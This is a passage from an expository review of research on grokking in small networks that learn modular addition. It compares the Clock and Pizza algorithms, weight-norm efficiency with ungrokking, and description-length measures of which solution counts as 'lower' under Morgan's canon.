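The extra factor also helps test which algorithm a network uses. After isolating a single circle in the network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also defined a score called distance irrelevance, which is low when the logit of the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs and high when it does not. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Adjusting the strength of attention between the two extremes switched networks from one algorithm to the other, with a fairly sharp transition.

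Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned to add, and around 10% of the deeper ones, met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for arranging the numbers in a circle. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add, so there may be generalizing solutions to modular addition that nobody has yet described.

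### How the neurons' waves add up

He et al. worked out how several hundred neurons, most of which carry a single wave, produce one clear answer. They studied the same kind of network, which has one layer of neurons and no attention, after training it on the complete table.

Each neuron's incoming weights form a cosine wave over the numbers 0 to 22. The wave has a phase φ, meaning the angle at which it starts. The weights from the neuron to the possible answers form another wave at the same frequency, with a phase of exactly 2φ. To keep the algebra simple, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. For inputs x and y, the neuron's contribution to the logit for answer j is then proportional to cos²(ω(x − y)/2), where ω is 2π times the frequency divided by p, multiplied by the sum of three terms:

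cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ).

The first term is useful because it peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on φ. The phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds the neurons' contributions. The useful term doesn't contain φ, so it adds up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among individually unreliable neurons.

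The squared cosine in front of the three terms plays the same role as the Pizza's extra factor, and it doesn't cancel. It creates false peaks at 2x and 2y. Suppose the network adds 3 and 6 modulo 23, with all 11 frequencies equally represented. In suitable units, the right answer, 9, gets 10.5, while 6 and 12 each get 4.75 and every other answer gets −1. The network is correct because the true peak is higher, and training can widen the gap by scaling up all of these values.

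To test whether squaring can stand in for ReLU, He and colleagues took networks trained with ReLU and replaced it with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to around 4%, the same as guessing, with cubes or no function at all. The network apparently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative totals alike.

### Where the waves come from

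Each neuron starts with random weights, so it begins as a mixture of waves at every frequency. He and colleagues describe what follows as a lottery, in which a small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. Let α be the size of a neuron's incoming wave at some frequency, β the size of its outgoing wave, and D the amount by which the outgoing phase differs from double the incoming one. Early in training, α grows at a rate of about 2pαβ cos D and β at about pα² cos D. Frequencies with large waves and a small D grow fastest, and D shrinks as they grow, which speeds them up further. The derivation assumes small starting weights, a squaring activation instead of ReLU, and training on the full table.

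Wang and colleagues object that this analysis starts by writing the weights as a sum of waves, without explaining why training favors waves over other patterns. They look for the reason in the addition table, where each row is the row above it shifted by one place. When the weights are small, how training changes them depends mainly on these shifts. Shifting turns most patterns into something different, but a shifted wave keeps its frequency and changes only its phase, so each frequency can grow independently of the others. The waves therefore follow from the structure of the training data, and researchers can derive them before looking inside any trained network.

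Wang and colleagues tested the same method on XOR and found the frequencies it predicted. For addition, their exact result requires the whole table with no false answers. They treat missing or false entries as random error around that result. They also argue that weight decay acts as a threshold, so neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough shrink towards zero.

### One algorithm or several

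McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

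A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. At frequency 14, the right answer gets a high logit, as do the answers 8 and 16 places away, while most others get lower ones. Frequency 35 gives high logits to a different set. Adding the logits picks out the answer that belongs to all the sets, at least approximately. McCracken and colleagues found that they could replace the first-layer neurons of many networks with pure waves without reducing accuracy, in designs with and without attention. With a modulus of 66, which does have smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it evenly, as expected if they were approximating the Chinese remainder theorem.

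In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that even the circuits of the two variants differ little. They examined each neuron's total input before ReLU in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. These totals formed the same disc of midpoints in both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network. They found similar results when they compared 703 networks of each design, and they conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

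This casts doubt on Nanda and colleagues' view that attention does much of the multiplying, but it is consistent with some of their other findings. They fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, and a neuron that receives a sum of two waves can still produce products of them.

The Clock's pattern of logits can also arise without attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave the two inputs separate weights in a network without attention, the neurons' combined response hardly depended on the distance between the inputs. For networks with separate input weights at p = 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, well above the original Clock network's 0.85. High distance irrelevance is therefore poor evidence that a network multiplies in the way the Clock requires.

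One recent result is evidence against the claim that the Clock never occurs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to add modulo 23, using the letters A to W for the numbers. Given pictures of two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. It grokked, and it relied on waves at a few frequencies. In this network, however, products of waves already dominated the totals entering the neurons, and the separate waves had largely disappeared. Attention seems to have multiplied the waves, much as Nanda and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding may hold only for the kinds of network they tested.

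Whether there is one algorithm or several depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare the variants to programs that carry out the same search procedure but store their data differently. At that level of detail, the Fourier algorithm is a single solution that can be compared with memorization. The Clock and the Pizza could still rank differently on a measure of "lower" that depends on the operations a circuit performs, since the Clock multiplies and the Pizza takes absolute values.

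## Lower as needing smaller weights

Nanda and colleagues explained cleanup, the last phase of grokking, by saying that the Fourier circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing solution. If the lower solution is the one that needs smaller weights, the generalizing solution would be lower, which reverses the traditional ranking of rote association below understanding a rule. This is one version of the parsimony reading of the canon, with parsimony measured by the size of the weights. However, "smaller weights" can mean two things, and much of the dispute over this explanation of grokking comes from confusing the two.

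### Total norm and efficiency

A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Researchers can calculate the norm at any step of training, and many studies plot it over a whole run. It includes every weight in the network, including those in the memorizing circuit, those in the generalizing circuit and any that do nothing useful.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The ratio of a circuit's logits to its weight norm depends on the scale of its weights. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases, for example, doubling every weight doubles the norm but quadruples the logits, so the ratio doubles. Varma and colleagues therefore scale the circuits to the same average logit and count the one with the smaller norm as more efficient.

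A network's total norm can rise even as it moves to a more efficient circuit. Suppose that, for a logit of 10, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 6 and the generalizing circuit a norm of 4. If a two-layer network switches to the generalizing circuit and also raises its logit to 40, it needs a norm of 8, which is larger than the 6 it had when memorizing.

Logits can also rise while the weight norm falls. In one ordinary run that Varma and colleagues examined, the network had memorized its training pairs by step 200, when its weight norm was highest. Over the next 1,300 steps the norm fell, while both circuits' estimated logits for the right answer rose. The loss on held-out pairs didn't begin to fall until around step 3,500.

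### Why weight decay rewards efficiency

Training favors large logits. A network's logits determine the probability it gives each answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is low when the right answer's probability is close to 1. If the right answer has a logit of 5 and the other 112 answers have 0, its probability is about 57%. Doubling the logit to 10 raises this to 99.5%. Varma and colleagues prove that once a network gets every training pair right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Without weight decay, the weights could keep growing indefinitely. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so they settle where further growth would increase the penalty more than it reduced the cross-entropy.

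Suppose a two-layer network contains two circuits that both fit the training pairs, and their logits add up. To contribute a logit of 1, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 and the generalizing circuit a norm of 1, so their squared weights sum to 4 and 1. In a two-layer network, this sum grows in proportion to the logit, so moving one unit of logit from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one lowers the network's total squared weight by 3. The training loss doesn't change, because the total logit stays the same. The total squared weight is therefore smallest when the generalizing circuit produces the whole logit.

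Varma and colleagues prove that the less efficient circuit disappears completely if multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c² or more. If the logits grow more slowly, both circuits survive, and the more efficient one is stronger. Their minimal simulation of grokking has the same norms of 2 and 1, but its logits grow as c to the power 1.2. Their formula then makes the generalizing circuit eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

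Efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay. In the simulation, a generalizing circuit that was more efficient but slower to learn began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing circuit. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the held-out loss fell together with the training loss. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing circuit, the held-out loss never fell.

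Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with two weights. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 will fit. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, the model quickly moves to 0 and 2, which give 10 as the answer to 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to 1 and 1, the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which gives the correct answer, 8. Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly when trained with a squared-error loss and very weak weight decay. After memorizing, they reduce their norm as directly as possible while keeping the training loss close to zero.

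The single fact fits the rule "double the second number" equally well. If that had been the rule, the model would have been right with weights of 0 and 2, and weight decay would have made it wrong. Weight decay favors small weights, but whether the solution with small weights is also the one that generalizes depends on the task.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that which solution is more efficient depends on the number of training pairs. In the hand-built addition table, for example, each neuron has four weights of size 1, counting the constant −1, so a table of n pairs has a norm of 2√n. Increasing the number of pairs from 1,000 to 4,000 doubles the norm from about 63 to about 126, but each stored answer still gets a logit of 1. The Fourier circuit already gives the right answer to every new pair, so it doesn't have to change.

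Trained memorizers work differently from the hand-built table, but they too have to change to fit nearly every new pair. Varma and colleagues expect that with fewer than about five pairs, memorizing is so easy that it needs a smaller norm than generalizing. The critical dataset size, at which the two solutions are equally efficient, is somewhere above that. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this size, because it changes the penalty on weights for both circuits alike.

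To test this, they trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 that each contained, as nearly as possible, only one kind of circuit. The memorizing networks were trained on random answers. They trained the generalizing networks on large training sets and checked that waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay, the random starting weights and the number of training pairs, then compared the norms of networks with similar logits. The norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of pairs, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm regardless of the number.

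Even with the same number of training pairs, networks with different starting weights differed considerably in efficiency. The memorizing networks varied much more than the generalizing ones, and at the extremes some of them were more efficient than generalizing networks. Varma and colleagues suspect that the starting weights influence which of many possible circuits a network finds, and that some circuits, such as those using certain sets of key frequencies, may need smaller weights than others. The measure therefore ranks individual circuits, and it ranks the two solutions only by what is typical of each.

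Experiments with random answers may also overstate how large the weights must be to memorize real sums, because a network memorizing real sums can store both orders of a pair as one fact. If so, the critical dataset size for real sums is larger than those experiments suggest.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency determines which circuit survives, removing training pairs should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table until they had fully generalized, then continued training on a small part of it. One set of runs used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten networks for each size. When the subset was small enough, the networks went back to giving wrong answers on most of the removed pairs, which they had once trained on. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%.

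Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped sharply within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also found ungrokking in many other tasks, including other kinds of modular arithmetic and combining rearrangements of objects, although the strength of weight decay made a difference in a few of these.

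Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Slow learning can't explain it, since the networks already had a generalizing circuit that gave the right answer for every remaining pair. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they are trained on new examples, but the researchers only removed examples. If training favors whichever circuit needs smaller weights, that explains why a network would stop using a circuit that still worked.

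The prediction is less clear close to the critical size. If the less efficient circuit disappears completely, each network should grok either fully or not at all. If both circuits can survive, a network should end up with a mixture and get some of the held-out pairs right. Varma and colleagues call a delayed rise to such partial accuracy semi-grokking, which their theory allowed but did not strictly require.

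They looked for semi-grokking by training ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12 to 16% of the table. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size because networks take far longer to grok as the training set shrinks. They relied on chance to produce some networks with an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% accuracy on held-out pairs.

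Many other runs passed through a similar stage. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because a more efficient generalizing circuit had formed. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training. The six cases are therefore weaker evidence of a stable balance than ungrokking is of a reversal.

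The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A semi-grokking network reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the circuits a network finds depend on its starting weights. The ungrokking figure may be closer to a true comparison of the two solutions, because the networks that started from random weights had not found the best circuits available. On the same small training sets, they finished with a higher training loss than networks that started from a generalizing circuit.

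### Grokking while the norm rises

Several studies have found networks that grok while their total norm increases. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 100 neurons on 90% of the addition table for p = 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked, and its generalizing solution had a larger norm than the memorizing solution before it. The researchers take this as evidence against the efficiency account.

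Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by a change in how the network learns. At first it is "lazy", meaning it fits the training pairs with such small changes to its weights that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Later, in a "rich" stage, it learns new features that generalize. The researchers eliminated grokking in a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues by changing only a constant that multiplies the network's output. Large starting weights also make a network lazier, which would explain why earlier researchers had linked grokking to the weight norm. But Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer stopped behaving like a linear model early in training and still grokked, so they conclude that the change from lazy to rich is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

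A rising norm need not refute the efficiency claim when a network is trained with cross-entropy, since the logits can keep growing, as in the example of the network whose norm went from 6 to 8. The result of Kumar and colleagues is harder to dismiss because they used squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If their network had already reached those targets when it memorized, they would have been comparing norms at nearly equal outputs, but they describe the early fit as imperfect. Also, without weight decay, nothing removes the weights that a network doesn't need, so its norm is only an upper limit on the norm that its solution requires.

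Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, raise a similar objection using a different method. They trained a teacher network to add modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained student networks to add modulo 107, partly by having them match the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the addition table, the students generalized even without weight decay, and their weight norms rose throughout. Networks without a teacher did not generalize from the same amount of data within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

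This refutes the idea that grokking requires a falling norm, and Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion. But we can infer little from it about efficiency, because the teacher had already learned a generalizing solution. The training pairs therefore weren't the only influence on which solution the students learned. Singh and colleagues also put the critical dataset size at about 25% of the table, but they measured whether a network generalizes within a limited training time. In the semi-grokking experiment, some networks generalized from about 12% of the table after millions of epochs.

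A deeper problem is that a network's ordinary weight norm can rise while the network learns to generalize. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on 40% of the addition table for p = 97, replacing weight decay with other penalties. One, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, favors having many weights at zero. Another favors weight matrices built from only a few patterns. Networks grokked under both penalties, and their ordinary weight norm rose under the first.

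Their result suggests that weights can be small in more than one way. The weights 3 and 4 have a norm of 5 and absolute values that sum to 7. For the weights 6 and 0, both measures are 6. The first pair is smaller by the norm and the second by the sum, so two researchers who both define "lower" as needing smaller weights could rank the same two circuits differently. Varma and colleagues' theorem about competing circuits covers a family of such measures, but they measured efficiency only with the ordinary norm.

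Notsawo and colleagues also describe a task on which weight decay leads to the wrong solution. The aim is to recover a list of 100 numbers, all but five of them zero, from 30 measurements. Penalizing absolute values recovers the list after a delay that resembles grokking. With weight decay alone, the model converges on a small-norm answer that fits the measurements but is not the original list. As in Musat's example, the solution with the smallest norm need not be the one that generalizes.

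None of these experiments compares the smallest norms that memorizing and generalizing circuits need to produce the same logits, so they don't overturn the efficiency ranking. That ranking depends less on what causes the switch than on which solution can work with smaller weights. The experiments do show that weight decay is only part of the explanation of grokking. Varma and colleagues accept this, and call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their account. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favors the generalizing circuit, but more weakly than weight decay does.

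### Holding the norm fixed

Even where the weight norm falls as a network generalizes, the fall could be a cause or an effect of generalization. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, ask whether a smaller norm helps the network find a generalizing solution, or whether finding one allows the norm to shrink without harming accuracy. They emphasize the effective learning rate, which is the size of each training step relative to the weight norm.

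Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm. They first let networks train freely on 40% of the addition table for p = 59. The norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the networks reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs when the norm was close to 54.6. In a second set of runs, they let each network memorize, and from then on they rescaled all its weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% accuracy for 16 networks at each setting.

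| Norm relative to free training | Norm | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all four norms, so no particular norm is necessary, but grokking took much longer at larger norms. Over most of the range, the delay roughly doubled each time the norm rose by a tenth of its free-training value. It grew more slowly near the top of the range. At the highest norm and the lower learning rate, no network grokked before step 20,000, and a few still hadn't when training stopped at step 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped such runs at step 20,000 and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

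The one exception in their other experiments was at p = 31, where networks held at 0.85 of their usual norm memorized the training pairs but did not grok in the time allowed. These weights may be too small for the generalizing solution to form efficiently.

The effective learning rate cannot account for most of the delay in these networks. Going from the lowest norm to the highest reduces the relative size of each step by only about a third, yet at the lower learning rate, networks with the highest norm took 19 times as long to grok as those with the lowest. Increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The delay also depended on the norm staying high. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of its usual value.

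The experiment counts against the idea that the norm must fall to a critical value, but it fits the efficiency account fairly well. Weight decay has almost no effect in this setup, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the rescaling restores them. After a network with a fixed norm fits its training pairs, it can still lower its loss by shifting weight from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one. This is an interpretation, since Truong and colleagues did not measure the two circuits separately. Kumar and colleagues' theory could explain the delay, because larger weights would keep the network in its lazy stage for longer.

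The results depend on the type of network. Many transformers have normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. In a one-layer transformer with such layers, holding the norm of any one group of weights at a high value at most doubled the wait before grokking. Removing the normalization layers brought back the exponential delay and made it about twice as steep, with the median wait rising from 718 steps at 0.85 of the usual norm to 73,966 at 1.15. Lyle and colleagues' method adds normalization layers, so the weight norm may matter in their networks mainly through the effective learning rate.

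### One function, many norms

Even without normalization layers, two networks that compute the same function can have very different norms. Multiplying the input to ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes.

The hand-built neuron that stores 60 + 70 = 17 computes ReLU(a₆₀ + b₇₀ − 1) and passes the result to the logit for 17 with a weight of 1. Its four weights, counting the constant, have a norm of 2. The rescaled neuron computes ReLU(10a₆₀ + 10b₇₀ − 10) and has an outgoing weight of 0.1. For the pair (60, 70), the ReLU now gives 10 instead of 1, but the logit is still 10 × 0.1 = 1. For every other pair, both versions give 0. Rescaling therefore leaves the neuron's output to the logit unchanged but raises its norm to about 17.3.

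Ranking these two neurons by norm would make one of them lower, although they store the same fact in the same way. Comparing the smallest norms with which each circuit can produce the required logits avoids this problem. This neuron's norm is smallest, at about 1.86, when its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. Weight decay pushes neurons towards this balance, so the networks that Varma and colleagues trained with weight decay are a reasonable basis for comparison. A network trained without weight decay, like that of Kumar and colleagues, may be far from its smallest norm.

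Normalization layers add to this freedom because they rescale their input to a standard size, so the weights just before them can shrink almost to nothing without changing the output. The norm that a circuit needs then depends mostly on the weights after the last normalization layer. Truong and colleagues found that in their transformer with normalization, only the norm of those final weights was nearly the same each time a network grokked.

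### How the ranking depends on the training set

In networks where the size of the weights controls the size of the logits, the generalizing solution is lower by this measure when the training set is well above the critical size, and the memorizing solution is lower when it is well below. With p = 113, the change seems to happen between about 800 and 2,000 pairs. Nanda and colleagues' main network trained on about 3,830 pairs, so its Fourier circuit was probably lower than the memorizing solution it replaced. Varma and colleagues note that for a small enough modulus, the whole table might contain too few pairs to reach the critical size. Memorizing would then always be lower.

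These rankings assume that both circuits belong to the same kind of network, fit the same training pairs and produce equal logits, and that we measure the size of the weights by the ordinary norm. Even then, an unusually efficient memorizing circuit can be lower than a typical generalizing one.

Psychologists traditionally rank rote association below understanding a rule, however many problems an animal has met. If "lower" means needing smaller weights, the ranking can reverse when the learner meets more examples, so a researcher would have to know how many examples the learner was trained on before applying the canon.

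## Lower as taking fewer bits to describe

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a stated code. Unlike the size of the weights, it can also measure the simplicity of things that have no weights, such as a table of answers or a written explanation. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of 8 equally likely answers takes 3 bits. Picking one of 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. If the canon is a rule of parsimony, the lower solution might be the one with the shorter description.

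A code can be a simple numbered list or a programming language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints an object. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) explains it with two long strings of digits. The first string is all ones, so a program can print it by repeating a single instruction. The second is random, so the program has to contain the digits themselves. No procedure can find the shortest program for every object, but the length of any program that prints an object is an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity.

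We could describe a trained network by the function it computes (its answer to each pair of numbers), by the weights that produce those answers, or by a researcher's explanation of how the weights produce them. These descriptions have very different lengths. A few characters are enough to define modular addition, while the weights of a small transformer that performs it take millions of bits.

### Bits for the function

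Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on about 3,830 pairs. If we take the pairs as given and list only their answers, at 6.82 bits each, the list takes about 26,100 bits. The full table has 12,769 answers and takes about 87,100 bits.

The Fourier algorithm produces all of these answers from a fixed program and a choice of key frequencies. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so specifying the choice takes about 22 bits. A Python expression that adds up five waves for each possible answer and picks the highest total takes about 80 characters, including the frequencies. At eight bits per character, that is about 640 bits, or a fortieth of the size of the list of training answers. The program's length doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

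The minimum description length principle turns this comparison into a rule for choosing models. The best model is the one with the smallest total of its own length and the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. As DeMoss and colleagues point out, a lookup table gains nothing by this standard. With the table, the data need no further bits, but the table itself takes 26,100 bits, as many as the data did without it. The Fourier algorithm also leaves nothing more to specify, and it takes only a few hundred bits to describe.

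The length of the list also depends on the code. Since a + b = b + a, a list could leave out the reverse of any pair it already includes. A random 30% of the table contains about 3,260 different pairs if we ignore order, so this list would take about 22,200 bits.

However, none of these figures is the Kolmogorov complexity of the memorizing solution. The training answers are sums, so a short program can generate them too. The shortest description of what the hand-built table does is probably something like "give the sum for the pairs on this list, and a tie for all others". The answers then take almost no bits to describe, but specifying which 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs are on the list takes about 11,200 bits if they were picked at random. A trained memorizer may need an even longer description, because it gives definite and mostly wrong answers to the other 8,939 pairs. If those answers followed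 no pattern, they would add about 61,000 bits.

The memorizing function takes more bits to describe than addition, mainly because it is addition with thousands of exceptions. By this measure the generalizing solution is lower, but the reason has little to do with how either network works.

### The choice of language

The Python expression `(a+b)%113` is a much shorter program for modular addition than the Fourier algorithm. It adds the numbers and takes the remainder, and it gives the same answer as the Fourier algorithm for every pair. It has nine characters, or 72 bits. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the shortest program, so the complexity of the function reflects a method that the network doesn't use. The 22 bits for the key frequencies help to specify the circuit, but they don't count toward the complexity of the function, since any suitable set of frequencies gives the same function.

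Someone who saw only the network's answers and preferred the shortest explanation would conclude that it adds the inputs and takes the remainder. This describes the answers correctly, but the network computes them in a different way. Morgan's remark that simplicity is not a necessary criterion of truth applies here.

The nine-character program is short because Python already contains whole numbers in order, an addition routine and a remainder routine. The network starts with none of these. If a description had to list the coordinates of each number, as the network's weights do, five frequencies would require ten values for each of 113 numbers, or 1,130 values, which take 9,040 bits at eight bits each. A plain list of training answers would be shorter than that description for up to about 1,325 pairs, but it is shorter than the program for only up to ten.

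A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Any general-purpose language can be used to write an interpreter for any other, so changing languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than the length of the interpreter, whatever object is being described. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, changing languages could not make a program of a few hundred bits longer than a list of 87,100 bits, but it could reverse almost any comparison between short descriptions.

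With p = 5, the whole table has 25 entries and takes 58 bits, nearly the same as the 56 bits for the Python expression `(a+b)%5`. If the table stores a+b and b+a as one entry, it has 15 entries and takes 35 bits, which is shorter than the program unless the instructions for reading the table are long. A language with a one-character command for modular addition would make the program shorter again. The task doesn't determine which language to use, so description length doesn't definitively rank the two explanations for very small tables.

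### Compressing the weights

The function takes the same number of bits to describe for every network that adds correctly, so to compare circuits we have to describe their weights. DeMoss and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 20% of the addition table. The answers in that 20% take about 17,400 bits. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, which take about 7 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, about 400 times as many as the answers.

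Much of the information in a trained network's weights is noise left over from their random starting values and from training. Noise can't be compressed, so the size of an ordinary compressed file of the weights mostly reflects noise. DeMoss and colleagues therefore discard detail that the network doesn't need, much as JPEG compression discards detail that a viewer won't notice.

Their procedure first looks for a simpler version of each weight matrix. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, but if it is close to a sum of ten simple patterns, it can be approximated using about 6,400 numbers. The procedure then rounds these numbers, so that 0.137 and 0.142 might both become 0.14, and compresses the result with bzip2, a standard file-compression program. It tries many combinations of settings and keeps the smallest file for which the network's loss changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

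They applied this procedure throughout training to networks learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some networks had no regularization. Others were regularized with weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty that favors matrices made of few patterns. In the networks with all three, compressed size rose during memorization and fell during generalization. In the unregularized networks, it also rose during memorization but stayed high, and these networks never generalized.

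The fall in compressed size depends on how one compresses the weights. With bzip2 alone, the size stayed almost flat during training, with slight dips around step 1,000, when the regularized networks generalized. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights before compressing them, the files were about twice as large as with the full procedure. The rise and fall was still visible in networks with all three kinds of regularization, but not in networks trained to add or subtract with weight decay alone. The extra penalty favors the kind of matrix that the full procedure compresses well, so the clearest results come from networks trained to score well on this measure.

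The main experiments also used a generous tolerance. A compressed network's loss could differ from the original's by up to 1, while assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.73. But the rise and fall appeared at other tolerances too.

Even a compressed network that generalizes probably takes more bits to describe than the table. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler compression. Since bzip2 can barely shrink noisy 32-bit numbers, this suggests a compressed size of around 200,000 bits, more than ten times as long as the list of training answers and more than twice as long as the full table. This estimate is rough, but results on generalization bounds also suggest that the network takes more bits.

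A generalization bound is a guaranteed limit on the error rate on unseen examples. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound equal to the training error plus a term close to √(K/2n), where K is the description length of the network and n is the number of training pairs. For addition, n is 2,554, so the extra term passes 1 when K is above roughly 5,100 bits, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. All the bounds they calculated were vacuous, although their own regularization method came closest to a useful one. A 72-bit program that fits the training pairs would have an error rate of at most about 13%, with 95% confidence.

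The compression results thus support the claim that a network becomes easier to compress as it generalizes, but not that its description is shorter than the table.

They also don't establish that its Kolmogorov complexity falls. On a computer that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the training code, the random seeds and the number of steps are enough to recreate the weights. For Nanda and colleagues' network, we only need to change the epoch number from about 1,400 to about 14,000 to get the weights after cleanup instead of those after memorizing, and the larger number takes 14 bits instead of 11. The memorizing weights might therefore have no higher Kolmogorov complexity than the generalizing ones. DeMoss and colleagues' procedure measures how much detail the weights must retain to keep the loss about the same, which seems closer to what people mean by a simple solution.

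### Bits and small weights

A network with small weights can still contain a lot of information. DeMoss and colleagues give a simplified formula in which a positive weight with maximum size λ and precision δ can hold log₂(λ/δ) bits. For example, a weight between 0 and 1 that is accurate to the nearest hundredth can hold about 6.6 bits. Halving the maximum size removes only one bit, which the network can regain by using finer differences between values. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks with weight decay do store detail in these finer differences, and they regard a small weight norm as only one of several ways for a network to be simple.

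Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, used a measure that doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups, from lowest to highest. Shrinking every weight in a layer by the same factor leaves the groups unchanged. They then cut the grid of group numbers into four-by-four blocks and looked up how often very small random programs produce each block. A block counts as simple if these programs produce it often, and repeating a block adds little to the total complexity.

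The score stayed high while the network memorized, then dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It was lowest at step 100,000, when the weights had formed visible horizontal and vertical bands. This is good evidence that the score didn't drop simply because weight decay shrank the weights. But the score measures how orderly the weights are, not the length of a description from which one could rebuild a working network, since a network with only four levels of weight might not be able to add.

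### Counting linear pieces

Another approach is to describe a network's computation as a collection of simpler ones. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear formula within each, so a network with more regions takes more formulas to describe. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) introduces a measure called the linear mapping number, which extends this idea to networks with smooth activation functions, where there are no sharp boundaries between regions.

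The linear mapping number is calculated by moving in a straight line from one input to another and checking how closely the outputs also follow a straight line. Repeating this for all pairs of inputs gives an estimate of how many groups the inputs form, where members of a group are connected by nearly straight lines. If the inputs form ten equal groups with perfect connections inside each group and none between groups, the linear mapping number is 10. The amount of information in the network is then roughly this number times the size of one linear formula.

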